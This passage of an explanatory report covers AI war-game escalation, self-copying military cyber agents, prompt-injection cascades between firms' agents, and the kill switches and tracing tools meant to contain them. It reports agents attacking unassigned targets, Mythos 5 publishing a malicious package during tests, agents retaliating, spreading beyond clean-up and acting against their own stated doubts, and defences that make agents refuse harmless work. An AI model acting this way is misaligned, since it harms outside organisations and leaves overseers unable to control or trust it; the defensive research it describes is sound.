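These mistakes are the opposite of those in the server example. The models did badly because they underestimated an opponent, which made it seem safe to push harder. Both kinds of error are failures of signalling, and Payne's games are good evidence that current models are prone to at least one of them. The games provide little evidence about the other two assumptions, because Payne gave the models full authority by design and had them move in turns, so neither could gain by being faster. He has published his code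 and results, so other researchers can rerun the games with newer models.

### Four objections to the simulations

The scenarios may have encouraged dramatic behaviour. Some put a regime's survival at stake, one of the two states had a risk-taking leader, and every game produced a winner and a loser. GPT-5.2's median peak score was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline, though Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenarios. The headline figures therefore depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. But an adviser whose advice changes this much with the framing is also easy to manipulate. A hostile state could try to feed it reports that make the situation look like a last chance.

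Nothing real was at stake in Payne's games, and a model may treat a simulated war as fiction. People also escalate in war games, where they face no real consequences. Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but real leaders were not playing a game, so human players are a better comparison. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. By Payne's account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, changed their answers readily with the framing, and could not model meaningful differences between opponents. So the aggression people show in games probably doesn't explain all of the models' escalation. But the models in that study are now old, and Payne's games had no human players, so it is unknown how experts would have done against the same opponents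 and deadlines.

The last objection is that only people have the authority to launch. The United States and China agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Two years later, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a broader understanding, saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it,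 and they still have to decide which actions count as major.

This objection is strong against reading Payne's results as a forecast of nuclear war, but weaker for cyber operations, which may not count as major, and for advice, which a tired official may simply approve. In the server example, g would stay at 1.125 if a reviewer approved every reply, but a reviewer who cut each reply by 15% would lower it to about 0.96, and the exchange would die down. Payne's models acted as leaders whose decisions no one reviewed, so we can't learn from his games which kind of reviewer a real government would have. Having a person review the model's advice before each move would test that.

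### Military cyber agents that spread beyond their targets

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that researchers have paid too little attention to software weapons, specifically AI agents that plan and carry out cyber operations for a state without human direction. These agents can copy themselves, whereas an armed drone that escapes control soon runs out of fuel or ammunition.

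They argue that a government gains leverage if it can cut off another country's electricity, fuel or water, so its agents would probably be designed to attack those services. A smaller power without nuclear weapons might also want to delegate authority deliberately, through a "cyber dead hand" that would retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed the government or cut it off. Competition would push states to deploy such agents before testing them properly.

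An agent could escape during an operation or while still in development. If it had spread copies of itself, or parts of its model, across many networks, it could, like the Toronto worm, recover from a partial clean-up, and defenders could never be sure they had found every piece.

Dubber and Lazar knew of no state that had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They thought existing AI tools could handle every stage of an attack except the last, carrying out the mission, where autonomous decision-making was still weak. GTG-1002, the state-sponsored campaign detected later that year, still needed human approval at key points. Since then, the Toronto worm has planned its own attacks, and OpenAI's agents have broken into a company nobody told them to attack, so the last stage now looks like less of an obstacle. Splitting a model between distant machines is still a serious obstacle.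 Dubber and Lazar concede that it slows the model down, and the model that Anthropic ran across television boxes was very slow.

One reply to critics who think such agents would be too fragile to work is that network traffic follows fixed rules and is easier to interpret than a battlefield. Another is that WannaCry and NotPetya caused more than $14 billion of damage without any ability to adapt.

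They propose three kinds of measure:

- **Limiting who has the agents.** Governments should not leak offensive tools or hand them to proxy groups, and researchers should weigh the risks before releasing relevant models or code.
- **Defences aimed at the agents.** These include software that detects unusual copying, decoy systems that lure an agent into isolation, and ways of feeding it corrupted data.
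- **Resilient infrastructure.** Operators should divide their networks into separate segments, and keep manual controls and offline backups.

The third group has the firmest basis, because manual controls at a waterworks help regardless of what caused the failure. Decoys and corrupted data would have to work on an agent that no defender has yet been able to study.

Dubber and Lazar argue against relying on an international ban because cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and because a state cannot prove what it has without revealing the software flaws that make the weapons useful. They also suggest that a ban would make defenders complacent, but offer no evidence. Their objection about proof applies less to an agreement to report accidents, because a government can warn that an agent is loose without disclosing how it works.

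### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China announced such an arrangement in September 2026. Earlier talks, in Switzerland in 2024, had gone badly. People who were there told the Los Angeles Times that American officials wanted to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese delegation treated it as almost theoretical and turned to US export controls. Shared alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model revived the idea in May 2026.

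*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House described a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The Chinese version refers to AI incidents. Neither quoted passage defines an incident.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* had different ideas of what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.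 Triolo also said both governments would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell each other.

Little of this was public by mid-November. Bessent had described a direct channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. As of late November, neither government is publicly known to have used it.

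A working channel between A and B could improve signalling. If a message from A persuaded B's system to count 105 servers instead of 125, and A's system corrected its own counts likewise, g would fall to 0.9 × 1.05, or about 0.95, and the exchange would shrink. But the message would have to arrive before B's system replied, which is unlikely if officials staff the line and the systems answer within a minute. B would also have to believe the message, even though a state that had attacked on purpose would have good reason to call the attack an accident.

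The sender also has to know what happened. OpenAI did not discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, the US government would have had nothing to tell the Chinese government during that week, while the Chinese government might have been deciding how to respond.

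## Stopping a cascade

A channel between governments, like the one the United States and China have announced, will usually be too slow to stop a cascade, so firms need most of their protection in place before the first message arrives. That protection can reduce any of the three factors in the reproduction number R: how many connections agents have, how many agents can send messages onward, and how many obey the messages they receive. Cutting any one factor by a quarter cuts R by a quarter.

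### Fewer connections, fewer writers, fewer that obey

A firm can reduce connections by letting its agents contact only current customers and suppliers. It can also remove permissions that agents rarely need, so that fewer of them can send messages to other agents. For example, an assistant that drafts replies can leave the sending to a person. Training, filters and warnings reduce the share of agents that obey harmful instructions.

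All of these measures have drawbacks. In the invented network from earlier, each affected agent writes to 8 systems, a quarter of those systems have an agent that can write onward, and 60% of those agents obey. R is therefore 1.2 and has to fall by more than a sixth to get below 1. Suppose the firms can also buy a filter with two settings. The mild setting stops 10% of attack messages and wrongly blocks 1% of useful ones, while the strict setting stops 30% and wrongly blocks 10%.

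| Change | R | Average chain, in systems | Useful messages affected, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | Can grow | 0 |
| 7 contacts instead of 8 | 1.05 | Can grow | 125 lost |
| 6 contacts instead of 8 | 0.90 | 10 | 250 lost |
| A fifth of the agents that write onward lose that permission | 0.96 | 25 | 200 wait for a person |
| Mild filter | 1.08 | Can grow | 10 lost |
| Strict filter | 0.84 | 6 | 100 lost |
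| 7 contacts and mild filter | 0.95 | 18 | 134 lost |
| 6 contacts and strict filter | 0.63 | 3 | 325 lost |

Neither dropping one contact nor using the mild filter brings R below 1 alone, but together they do. The strict filter brings R below 1 by itself and loses fewer messages, but its catch rate depends on the attacker's wording. If a reworded message lowered that rate to 10%, R would rise back to 1.08. With six contacts, R would be no higher than 0.9 even if the filter caught nothing.

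The table's figures are calculated as if every contact carried the same amount of useful traffic, so they probably overstate how much is lost by cutting connections. If the two least-used contacts carry only 5% of useful messages, dropping them loses 50 messages per 1,000 instead of 250. R still falls to 0.9, because an attack that writes to every contact spreads through rarely used contacts as much as busy ones.

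It also assumes that the three factors are independent, and they may not be. *Architecture matters for multi agent security* tested six models in groups with different roles, connections and memory. The same model could refuse a harmful task in one arrangement and carry it out in another, and the safest pattern of connections in one setting was the riskiest in another. Although the tests measured compliance with harmful requests rather than spread, they suggest that a firm should remeasure how often its agents obey after changing the connections between them.

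### Slowing a cascade down

Limiting how fast an agent can send messages lowers R only if somebody is isolating affected agents in the meantime. Suppose an affected agent writes to one new system an hour and its owner isolates it after eight hours, when it has reached eight systems. Halving its rate cuts that to four and lowers R from 1.2 to 0.6. If nobody is looking for the agent, it still reaches all eight, but takes sixteen hours. A limit on messages to new recipients need not slow ordinary work much, since most useful bursts of messages, such as a morning's delivery notices, go to known ones.

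Pauses are less useful for email agents than they were for the E-mini in 2010. Traders could cancel their orders during the five-second halt, but a planted message will still be in the inbox when the agents restart, unless someone deletes it. Stopping an agent also does not undo what it has already sent. In an example from Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, another system goes on processing a payment instruction after the agent that sent it has stopped. The article also summarises August 2026 guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises that ending an agent's own processes may not be enough, so an emergency stop may have to cut the agent's network access and its link to the machines running its model.

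Requiring human approval for irreversible acts reduces the harm each affected agent does, but it lowers R only if it also covers outgoing messages. It works best when requests for approval are rare. If the haulier in the invented insulin case had required approval for every cancelled delivery, its clerk might have approved hundreds of routine cancellations a week and hardly read them. A rule that applied only when an agent cancelled more than ten deliveries at once would have produced one unusual request. Without requiring anyone's approval, the haulier could also have delayed each cancellation by an hour so that it could be reversed in that time.

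### What tests on groups of agents have found

The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) lists Lee and Tiwari's labels for messages from other agents among the main defences for communication between agents. Such labels would not have saved the insulin deliveries, because the haulier's agent was supposed to act on messages from the wholesaler's agent. A label showing that the request began in an outsider's email would have been more useful, but the wholesaler's assistant would have had to keep it attached when rewriting the request.

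The best-known measurement of the drawbacks of defences comes from *Multi-Agent Security Tax* by Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025). They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and planted in one agent an instruction to sabotage the laboratory. They ran 36 simulations for each combination of five OpenAI models and five conditions, and counted how often the laboratory survived. In a separate experiment, they counted how many odd but harmless requests the agents accepted.

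Two of the defences were written instructions. The other two, which the researchers called vaccines, were false memories of having handled an unrelated malicious message safely. The table gives averages across the models.

| Defence | Laboratory survived | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to beware of suspicious messages | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to counter their spread as well | 87.8% | 60.7% |
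| False memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| False memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

With the instructions, one version of GPT-4o protected the laboratory in every run, up from 81%, but its acceptance of harmless requests fell from 92% to 26% with the milder instruction and 17% with the stronger one. The false memories caused almost no such drop on average, so the "tax" in the paper's title applies mainly to instructions. A general warning may make the agent treat anything unusual as suspicious, whereas a false memory gives it one example of what to refuse.

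These results are limited because the models date from 2024 and the attacks were simple. Odd requests are a severe test of cooperation, so the loss on ordinary work would probably be smaller. The false memories worked because the agents believed a record of something that had never happened, and attackers exploit that same trust.

The agents in the laboratory mostly reworded the malicious instruction as they passed it on, so a filter looking for the original text would have missed much of the spread. *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector that looks for changes in agents' behaviour instead. It reads the messages passing through a group and sorts the agents into attackers, agents influenced by an attacker, and unaffected agents. Because influence has to arrive through a neighbour, the detector rechecks any agent that looks affected but has no suspicious neighbours. It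 then replaces the attackers with copies of a trusted agent and uses a language model to correct what the affected agents write.

When an attack used the tools of agents running on GPT-4o-mini, 67.5% of the agents misbehaved after three rounds of messages without the detector, compared with 2.1% when it was in use. When the attack used the agents' stored memories, the share was 38.3% without the detector and 6.1% with it. In a group of 50 agents, the share rose from 13.3% to 17.3% over three rounds without the detector and fell from 10.2% to 9.2% with it. Removing only the original attackers was not enough, because the agents they had already influenced kept spreading the material.

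The detector added less than 10% to the amount of text the models processed. But it needs at least one round of messages before it can find anything, and the attacks came from fixed collections, so no attacker was trying to get past it. It also needs access to every message in the group. A company can arrange that for its own agents, but the wholesaler and the haulier would have to let a shared monitor read their correspondence.

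Zhou and colleagues also tested an inspector, an extra agent that reviews and corrects the others' messages. When attackers argued for wrong answers to common-sense questions, the inspector cut the share of agents giving wrong answers from 59% to 27% with GPT-4o-mini. With Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, the share fell only from 79% to 76%, so a firm that changes its model has to test its safeguards again.

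Protective messages can also spread. The false memory of warning others encouraged agents in the laboratory to alert their colleagues. Similarly, Doug warned Mira about a persistent researcher, and one agent's post about privacy influenced others on Microsoft's platform. These warnings follow the same routes as the attack and need no central monitor. But they depend on agents believing one another, so a false warning could spread just as well.

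### When a defence feeds the cascade

Some defences have done harm in tests. In Zhou and colleagues' arithmetic task, 18% of GPT-4o-mini agents misbehaved or answered wrongly with no defence, and 27–36% did so with rival defences, depending on which of the three was used. This measure includes ordinary mistakes, so the defences may have disrupted correct work more than they prevented misbehaviour. Peigné and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 protected the laboratory in 86% of runs without a defence and 67% with the stronger instruction. Each figure comes from 36 runs, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

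A defence can also be the attacker's way in, as Trivy was for the firms that scanned their software with its altered version.

There is good evidence that attackers adapt to filters, as GPT-Red did in training and hackerbot-claw apparently did after refusals. An attacker learns from a clear refusal which wording failed. A filter could discard messages silently instead, but then honest senders would not know their messages had failed either.

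Automatic blocking might also make two firms' agents fight, but this is less certain. Anthropic's agents did treat blocked accounts as sabotage and retaliated, but they were copies of one model sharing a server. Between firms, a similar fight could start when the wholesaler's filter blocks a genuine message from the haulier. The haulier's agent would get no confirmation, so it would resend the message more and more often. The filter would treat the burst as an attack and block the haulier completely, and the haulier's agent would react by suspending the wholesaler's deliveries. Each step resembles something agents or filters already do, but no experiment has yet tested the whole loop between independent firms.

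Shared defences are another danger supported mainly by argument. Suppose an attack message has to pass five firms' filters, each of which misses 10% of such messages. If the filters fail independently, one message in 100,000 gets through all five. If all five firms use the same filter, one in ten does. A shared filter could also block a genuine message at all five firms at once. But a shared supplier can fix a known fault everywhere in a day, which five separate suppliers might not manage.

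### Who can switch off what

The developer of an AI model often does not control the machines or connections that a cascade uses. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) therefore examines who has technical control at each level, from the chips to the network. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) covers six responses to an AI system that has escaped its operator's control, and how each could fail. The table applies both analyses to misuse.

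| Who | What they can stop | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Accounts, and models on its own machines | Copies elsewhere; intruders using stolen passwords |
| Firm running an agent | The agent, its passwords and its connections | Instructions already sent; access the firm does not know about |
| Email, code or cloud platform | Accounts and connections on that platform | Traffic through other channels |
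| Data centre operator | Machines in its buildings | Copies in other buildings |
| Network companies | A site's links to the internet | Traffic by any route they miss |
| Electricity company | Supply from the grid | Machines on backup power |

Nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. A website can remove the file, but stopping each existing copy requires access to the machine it runs on. Some closed models are nearly as hard for their developers to stop. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a firm licenses a closed model, adapts it and runs it on rented machines, so the developer cannot shut it down.

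Cutting electricity is a weak last resort. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Their analysis excludes misuse because the authorities can order a human operator to stop. But a criminal may ignore the order or live abroad, so the obstacles the paper describes would often apply to misuse too.

Each of these switches can be narrow or broad. A provider can suspend one account or a whole model, and a network company can block one address or thousands. Broad stops also harm bystanders. If a provider suspended a model to stop an attacker, a hospital that uses the same model to schedule its staff would lose it too. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that suddenly losing a model could disrupt the firms that rely on it.

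Stopping only the affected agents takes preparation. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* recommends giving each agent its own identity, separate from that of the person who launched it, so that a firm can cut off the agent without locking out the employee. It also raises the question of whether the supplier or the customer should hold the switch when an agent is built into business software. Firms can settle this in advance and practise shutdowns. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes "stand-down drills", in which an organisation orders a team of agents to stop, then checks that they have lost their access and are no longer doing anything. Checking for activity is the more important step, because Cline and Aqua both thought they had removed an attacker's access when they had missed a credential.

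### Restricting releases or strengthening defences

People who would restrict the release of powerful models argue that publication is the one step nobody can reverse. A provider that hosts its model can ban an initiator, as Anthropic banned GTG-1002, and can fix a weakness for every user at once. Respondents to Halstead and Righetti's survey, still assuming that AI could help people develop elite exploits, compared unrestricted open release with two alternatives. These were hosting the model with safeguards and giving it to vetted defenders four months before its open release. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that either alternative would reduce the risk.

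Respondents disagreed widely about how much. They expected the safeguards to stop mainly less skilled attackers. Several doubted that four months would be long enough, and some argued that the later open release would cancel most of the benefit.

Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, argues for concentrating on defence. Skilled attackers can already use capable open-weight models, so safeguards on hosted models cannot prevent them from misusing AI. Rescorla advises firms to assume that any agent reading outside material may misbehave, and to limit the damage it can do. Rescorla also wants trusted developers to offer open-weight models, because users might otherwise depend on developers they have less reason to trust.

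His own evidence offers some support for restrictions. He thinks AI currently helps attackers more than defenders and may do so for some time. He reports that the best Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have usually been six months to a year behind the leading closed ones, although the gap has narrowed on some tasks. A restriction by the leading American companies might therefore give defenders about six months to a year. The delay is valuable only if firms use it to repair their systems, and many are slow to do so.

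The case for restricting a model is strongest when it is much better at attacking than any public model, and weak when it only matches models people can already download. The case for stronger defences is firmer, because removing permissions an agent doesn't need lowers R whichever model the initiator uses.

### Ordering a stop across several companies

In the United States, stopping AI systems across several companies would today depend mainly on the companies agreeing to do it. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an AI system's power at short notice. If private firms refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court, which takes time. Companies can cooperate without an order, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did when they compared credentials on 20 July, but the intrusion had ended a week earlier.

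Congress is considering the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. The bill was still in committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and whose operator earned at least $500 million in the previous year from offering them to others. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and defying an emergency order could cost them $20 million a day.

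The bill would probably not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems offered to other people, whereas most of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased model in a test. The reporting deadline is also too long to help contain an attack like this one, which lasted less than three days. A separate proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act, failed to get fast-track approval in the Senate in September.

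California's government published a more detailed plan in November. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials could order an immediate halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that would work and lift the order once the danger had passed. Developers could challenge an order in court, but it would take effect first. The legislature would first have to create this power, which the state doesn't have today. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the plan would cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and require large developers to show that they can shut their models down.

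That demonstration partly answers a criticism by Colgan and colleagues, who found that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. But the American proposals are designed for a dangerous model with an identifiable developer. In the insulin case, the damage came from two ordinary agents at two firms, possibly running on different companies' models, and neither model was unusually dangerous. California law currently defines a catastrophe as an event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Even if the shortage eventually met that definition, officials might not recognise it in time, and shutting down either model would not restore the deliveries.

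Firms that exchange messages through agents would need their own arrangement. Feldgoise and colleagues list what anyone ordering a stop must know, including where the incident began, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them. The wholesaler and the haulier could agree most of this in their contract. They could also agree on an emergency notice that would make the haulier's agent disregard everything the wholesaler had sent that day and restore any deliveries it had cancelled.

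However, a fraudster could forge such a notice to undo genuine orders. The haulier's staff could guard against that by calling the wholesaler on a number they already had, but a firm with several hundred partners could not make all the calls in time. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes BlockA2A, a system that could automate part of the work. It gives agents at different organisations verifiable identities, keeps a shared record of their messages and lets the organisations revoke an agent's access. The survey treats secure large-scale coordination as an unsolved problem, particularly where nobody controls all the channels agents use to communicate.

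## Tracing a cascade back to its start

Firms can stop a cascade without knowing who started it, as Hugging Face did in July 2026, but the same person may then try again. To trace the cascade back, an investigator has to establish which system took the harmful step, which earlier input caused that step, and which person supplied that input.

The answers can point to different parties. Suppose the invented insulin case involves four agents at three firms. The fraudster emails both the wholesaler and a warehouse company that stores its goods, and each firm's assistant passes his request to the haulier. One of the haulier's two agents keeps supplier records and marks the old record invalid when either assistant's message arrives. The other plans deliveries and cancels everything booked under an invalid record.

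The haulier's delivery agent made the harmful cancellations after receiving false requests from the wholesaler and the warehouse company. The fraudster was behind those requests but never contacted the haulier. Removing the wholesaler's note would not have saved the insulin, because the warehouse company's note alone was enough to cause the cancellations.

### Replaying the record with one step changed

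Investigators usually test whether a step mattered *counterfactually*, by replaying the record with that step changed and seeing whether the outcome changes. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses this test to define the *decisive error* in a failed run. It is the earliest step for which correcting it, and then doing everything after it properly, would have made the run succeed.

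In the four-agent case, correcting either assistant's note alone changes nothing, so neither note is decisive. The earliest decisive step is the haulier's change to the supplier record. The investigator would have to remove both notes at once to discover that they mattered, and with ten suspect inputs there are 1,023 combinations to try. *DCFA* (2026) favours looking for the decisive error because it is the most useful place to make a repair. The haulier could add a check there, but finding that step does not identify who started the cascade.

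Some harms have no decisive step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses the term *diffuse causation* for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions. Anthropic's job-queue test came close to this, because removing any one of the 2.4 million requests would have made no difference.

Replay results are also uncertain because a model can respond differently to the same text. Suppose the haulier's agents cancel the deliveries in 60% of replays with the notes and 40% without them. An investigator would need nearly 100 replays of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the notes never prevent a cancellation, about 40 of every 60 cancellations that follow them would have happened anyway. The investigator cannot tell from the replays whether the real cancellation was one of those 40.

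In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) deal with this variation by measuring how the chance of success changes during a run. They restarted a coding agent from many points in each of 47 failed runs, about 331 times per run, and counted how often it then succeeded. A step's share of the failure is the drop in the chance of success at that step, divided by the chance at the start of the run. If the chance starts at 60% and falls to 45%, 15% and zero over three steps, their shares are 25%, 50% and 25%.

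In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the loss. The researchers gave the transcripts to four OpenAI models and asked each to name the first mistake. Only 7 of 188 answers named the step where the chance of success fell most, and at about two-thirds of the steps the models chose, it did not fall at all. Two of the models reported a mistake in 8 out of 10 runs that had succeeded.

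The restarts were also imprecise. In simulations based on the measured runs, the full procedure found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time. It was better at finding a point after which the agent had little chance of recovering, and did so in all 47 runs. In a cascade, investigators could use that point to work out how long anyone had to intervene.

Shen and colleagues studied single agents on isolated machines and still could not exactly reproduce about a quarter of the runs they tried. Replaying a chain across several firms would mean restoring each firm's files, inboxes and models to their earlier state. One missing model can prevent this, as happened when OpenAI locked away the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

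### How often AI finds the right agent and step

Most automated tools read the log without replaying anything and name the agent and step that seem to be at fault. To test such tools, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failures in 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures and were initially unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

The best method found the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases. A different method was best at finding the decisive step, but it was right in only 14.2% of cases, compared with about 12% for random guessing. On logs of 93–130 steps, every method's accuracy was close to zero.

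The step that caused a failure is hard to find partly because the error may become visible only later. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Who&When case in which one agent correctly retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another misread it at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. The DeFA method maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then follows the error through the map. In this case, it correctly chose step 16.

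*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) also works back from the final result, but gives the model full details only of the steps connected to that result. Luo, Ling and Fang also tested their tool on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a dedicated model and tested it on another set, TracerTraj. The table compares these results with those from 2025.

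| Test | Tool | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Zhang and colleagues, best method for each column | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | Luo and colleagues, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Who&When | Deng and colleagues, using GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, selected text cases | Deng and colleagues, using GLM-5.2 | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| TracerTraj | Jiang and colleagues | 81.0% | 63.3% |
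| LongRCA | Luo and colleagues, using GLM-5.3-Flash | 52.3% | 23.6% |

The set-ups differ, so small gaps between rows mean little. Part of the progress on Who&When comes from better models. Luo and colleagues used the simplest of the 2025 methods, giving Claude Sonnet 5.5 the whole log at once, and the model found the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 28%.

Scores on Who&When Pro are high largely because of how its creators made the failures. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, they inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. Each case therefore has a single known cause. Deng and colleagues found that, with the same model, the whole-log method chose the right step in 70% of their Pro cases but only 18% of the original Who&When cases.

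The original benchmark has weaknesses too. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) describes it as small, with little variety in its agents and tasks. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) disputes the idea that each failure has one correct answer, and collects answers and reasons from several annotators.

LongRCA is probably the best guide to tracing a cascade, because its logs are long. The best tool tested on LongRCA found the exact step less than a quarter of the time and came within five steps in 36% of cases. A real cascade would usually be harder to trace, because these tools had the log of a whole system and no attacker was trying to mislead them. For now, they can help an investigator decide where to look first, but their answers are not proof.

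### Anthropic's searches of its own records

An investigator also has to find the right logs, and a company can overlook some of its own. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic and the partner that built the tests had learned of the faulty set-up only the week before. Anthropic acknowledged that both could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

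Anthropic initially found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's later assessment, the scan relied on an AI search that missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the missing set in August while gathering records for METR, and found a fourth incident in it, from January.

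Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that had signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test, because a search that missed 30% of incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time.

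Anthropic had the easiest conditions for tracing, since one company held the transcripts and each run had a single agent. It still missed an incident at first because it misjudged which transcripts to search. A firm that reports finding nothing in its logs should therefore also say which logs it searched and how it chose them.

Understanding why the agents acted was harder. In July, Anthropic said Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic later decided that it had relied too much on what Claude wrote. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from that run on its own, and the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence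 as real only about 1% of the time.

Anthropic also used the counterfactual method, replaying parts of the transcripts with the evidence changed. At the point just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, adding clearer signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it continued to act outside the test environment in about 45% of replays either way, so its stated doubts about the simulation apparently had little effect on its actions. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route.

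In another incident, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. In most replays from points in that transcript, it continued the attack. Anyone who read only the original transcript could have concluded that the model was much more cautious than it was. The replays are limited evidence, because Claude simulated some of the responses from outside systems and each replay began partway through a run that had already gone wrong.

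### What tracing between companies would need

Each company in a chain may have good logs but be unable to connect them to the other companies' logs. Hugging Face and OpenAI needed nine days from the first break-in to connect theirs. An identifier attached to every agent's messages could have sped this up. It would need to show which firm runs the agent and distinguish that agent from others using the same model. Recipients would also have to verify the identifier, because anyone could copy it.

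A second record would show who authorised the agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes *causal attribution* (which agent caused an outcome) from *principal attribution* (who authorised the agent's action). In the insulin case, the haulier authorised the cancellations by giving its agent a general rule about invalid records, though nobody there wanted to cancel the insulin. If one agent passes work to another, the record has to show the whole chain of permissions back to a person or firm.

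Investigators also need to match messages across the firms' logs. Because agents often reword what they receive, each outgoing message should carry its own number and the number of the message that prompted it. The numbers also help establish the order of events even when the firms' clocks disagree. If the haulier's clock ran five seconds slow, its log could show a cancellation happening before the wholesaler sent the note that caused it.

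Logs are no use if a firm deletes them before anyone asks for them. Anthropic found its January incident in August, by which time transcripts kept for only 90 days would have been gone. Some investigations take years, as the investigation of Navinder Sarao did. Clean-up can also destroy evidence, as when OpenAI erased the messages on its agents' first board.

BlockA2A would meet several of these needs with its verifiable identities and shared record of messages. Investigators do not appear to have had anything like it in the published accounts of the 2025 and 2026 intrusions. The closest thing was the public payment record in the Grok and Bankr case, which showed where the money went.

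Slow adoption of record-keeping would limit its benefit for everyone, because a single firm without logs can end the search if it has no record of what prompted the message it sent. If half of all firms kept suitable records, each independently of the others, only about 6% of chains through four firms would be fully traceable. At 90% adoption, the figure would be about 66%.

The main objection is privacy. A shared log of the haulier's messages would reveal its customers, its prices and which pharmacies had ordered which medicines. A permanent identifier could also let companies track everything a person's agent did for them, much as advertisers track people across websites. A central store would also attract thieves.

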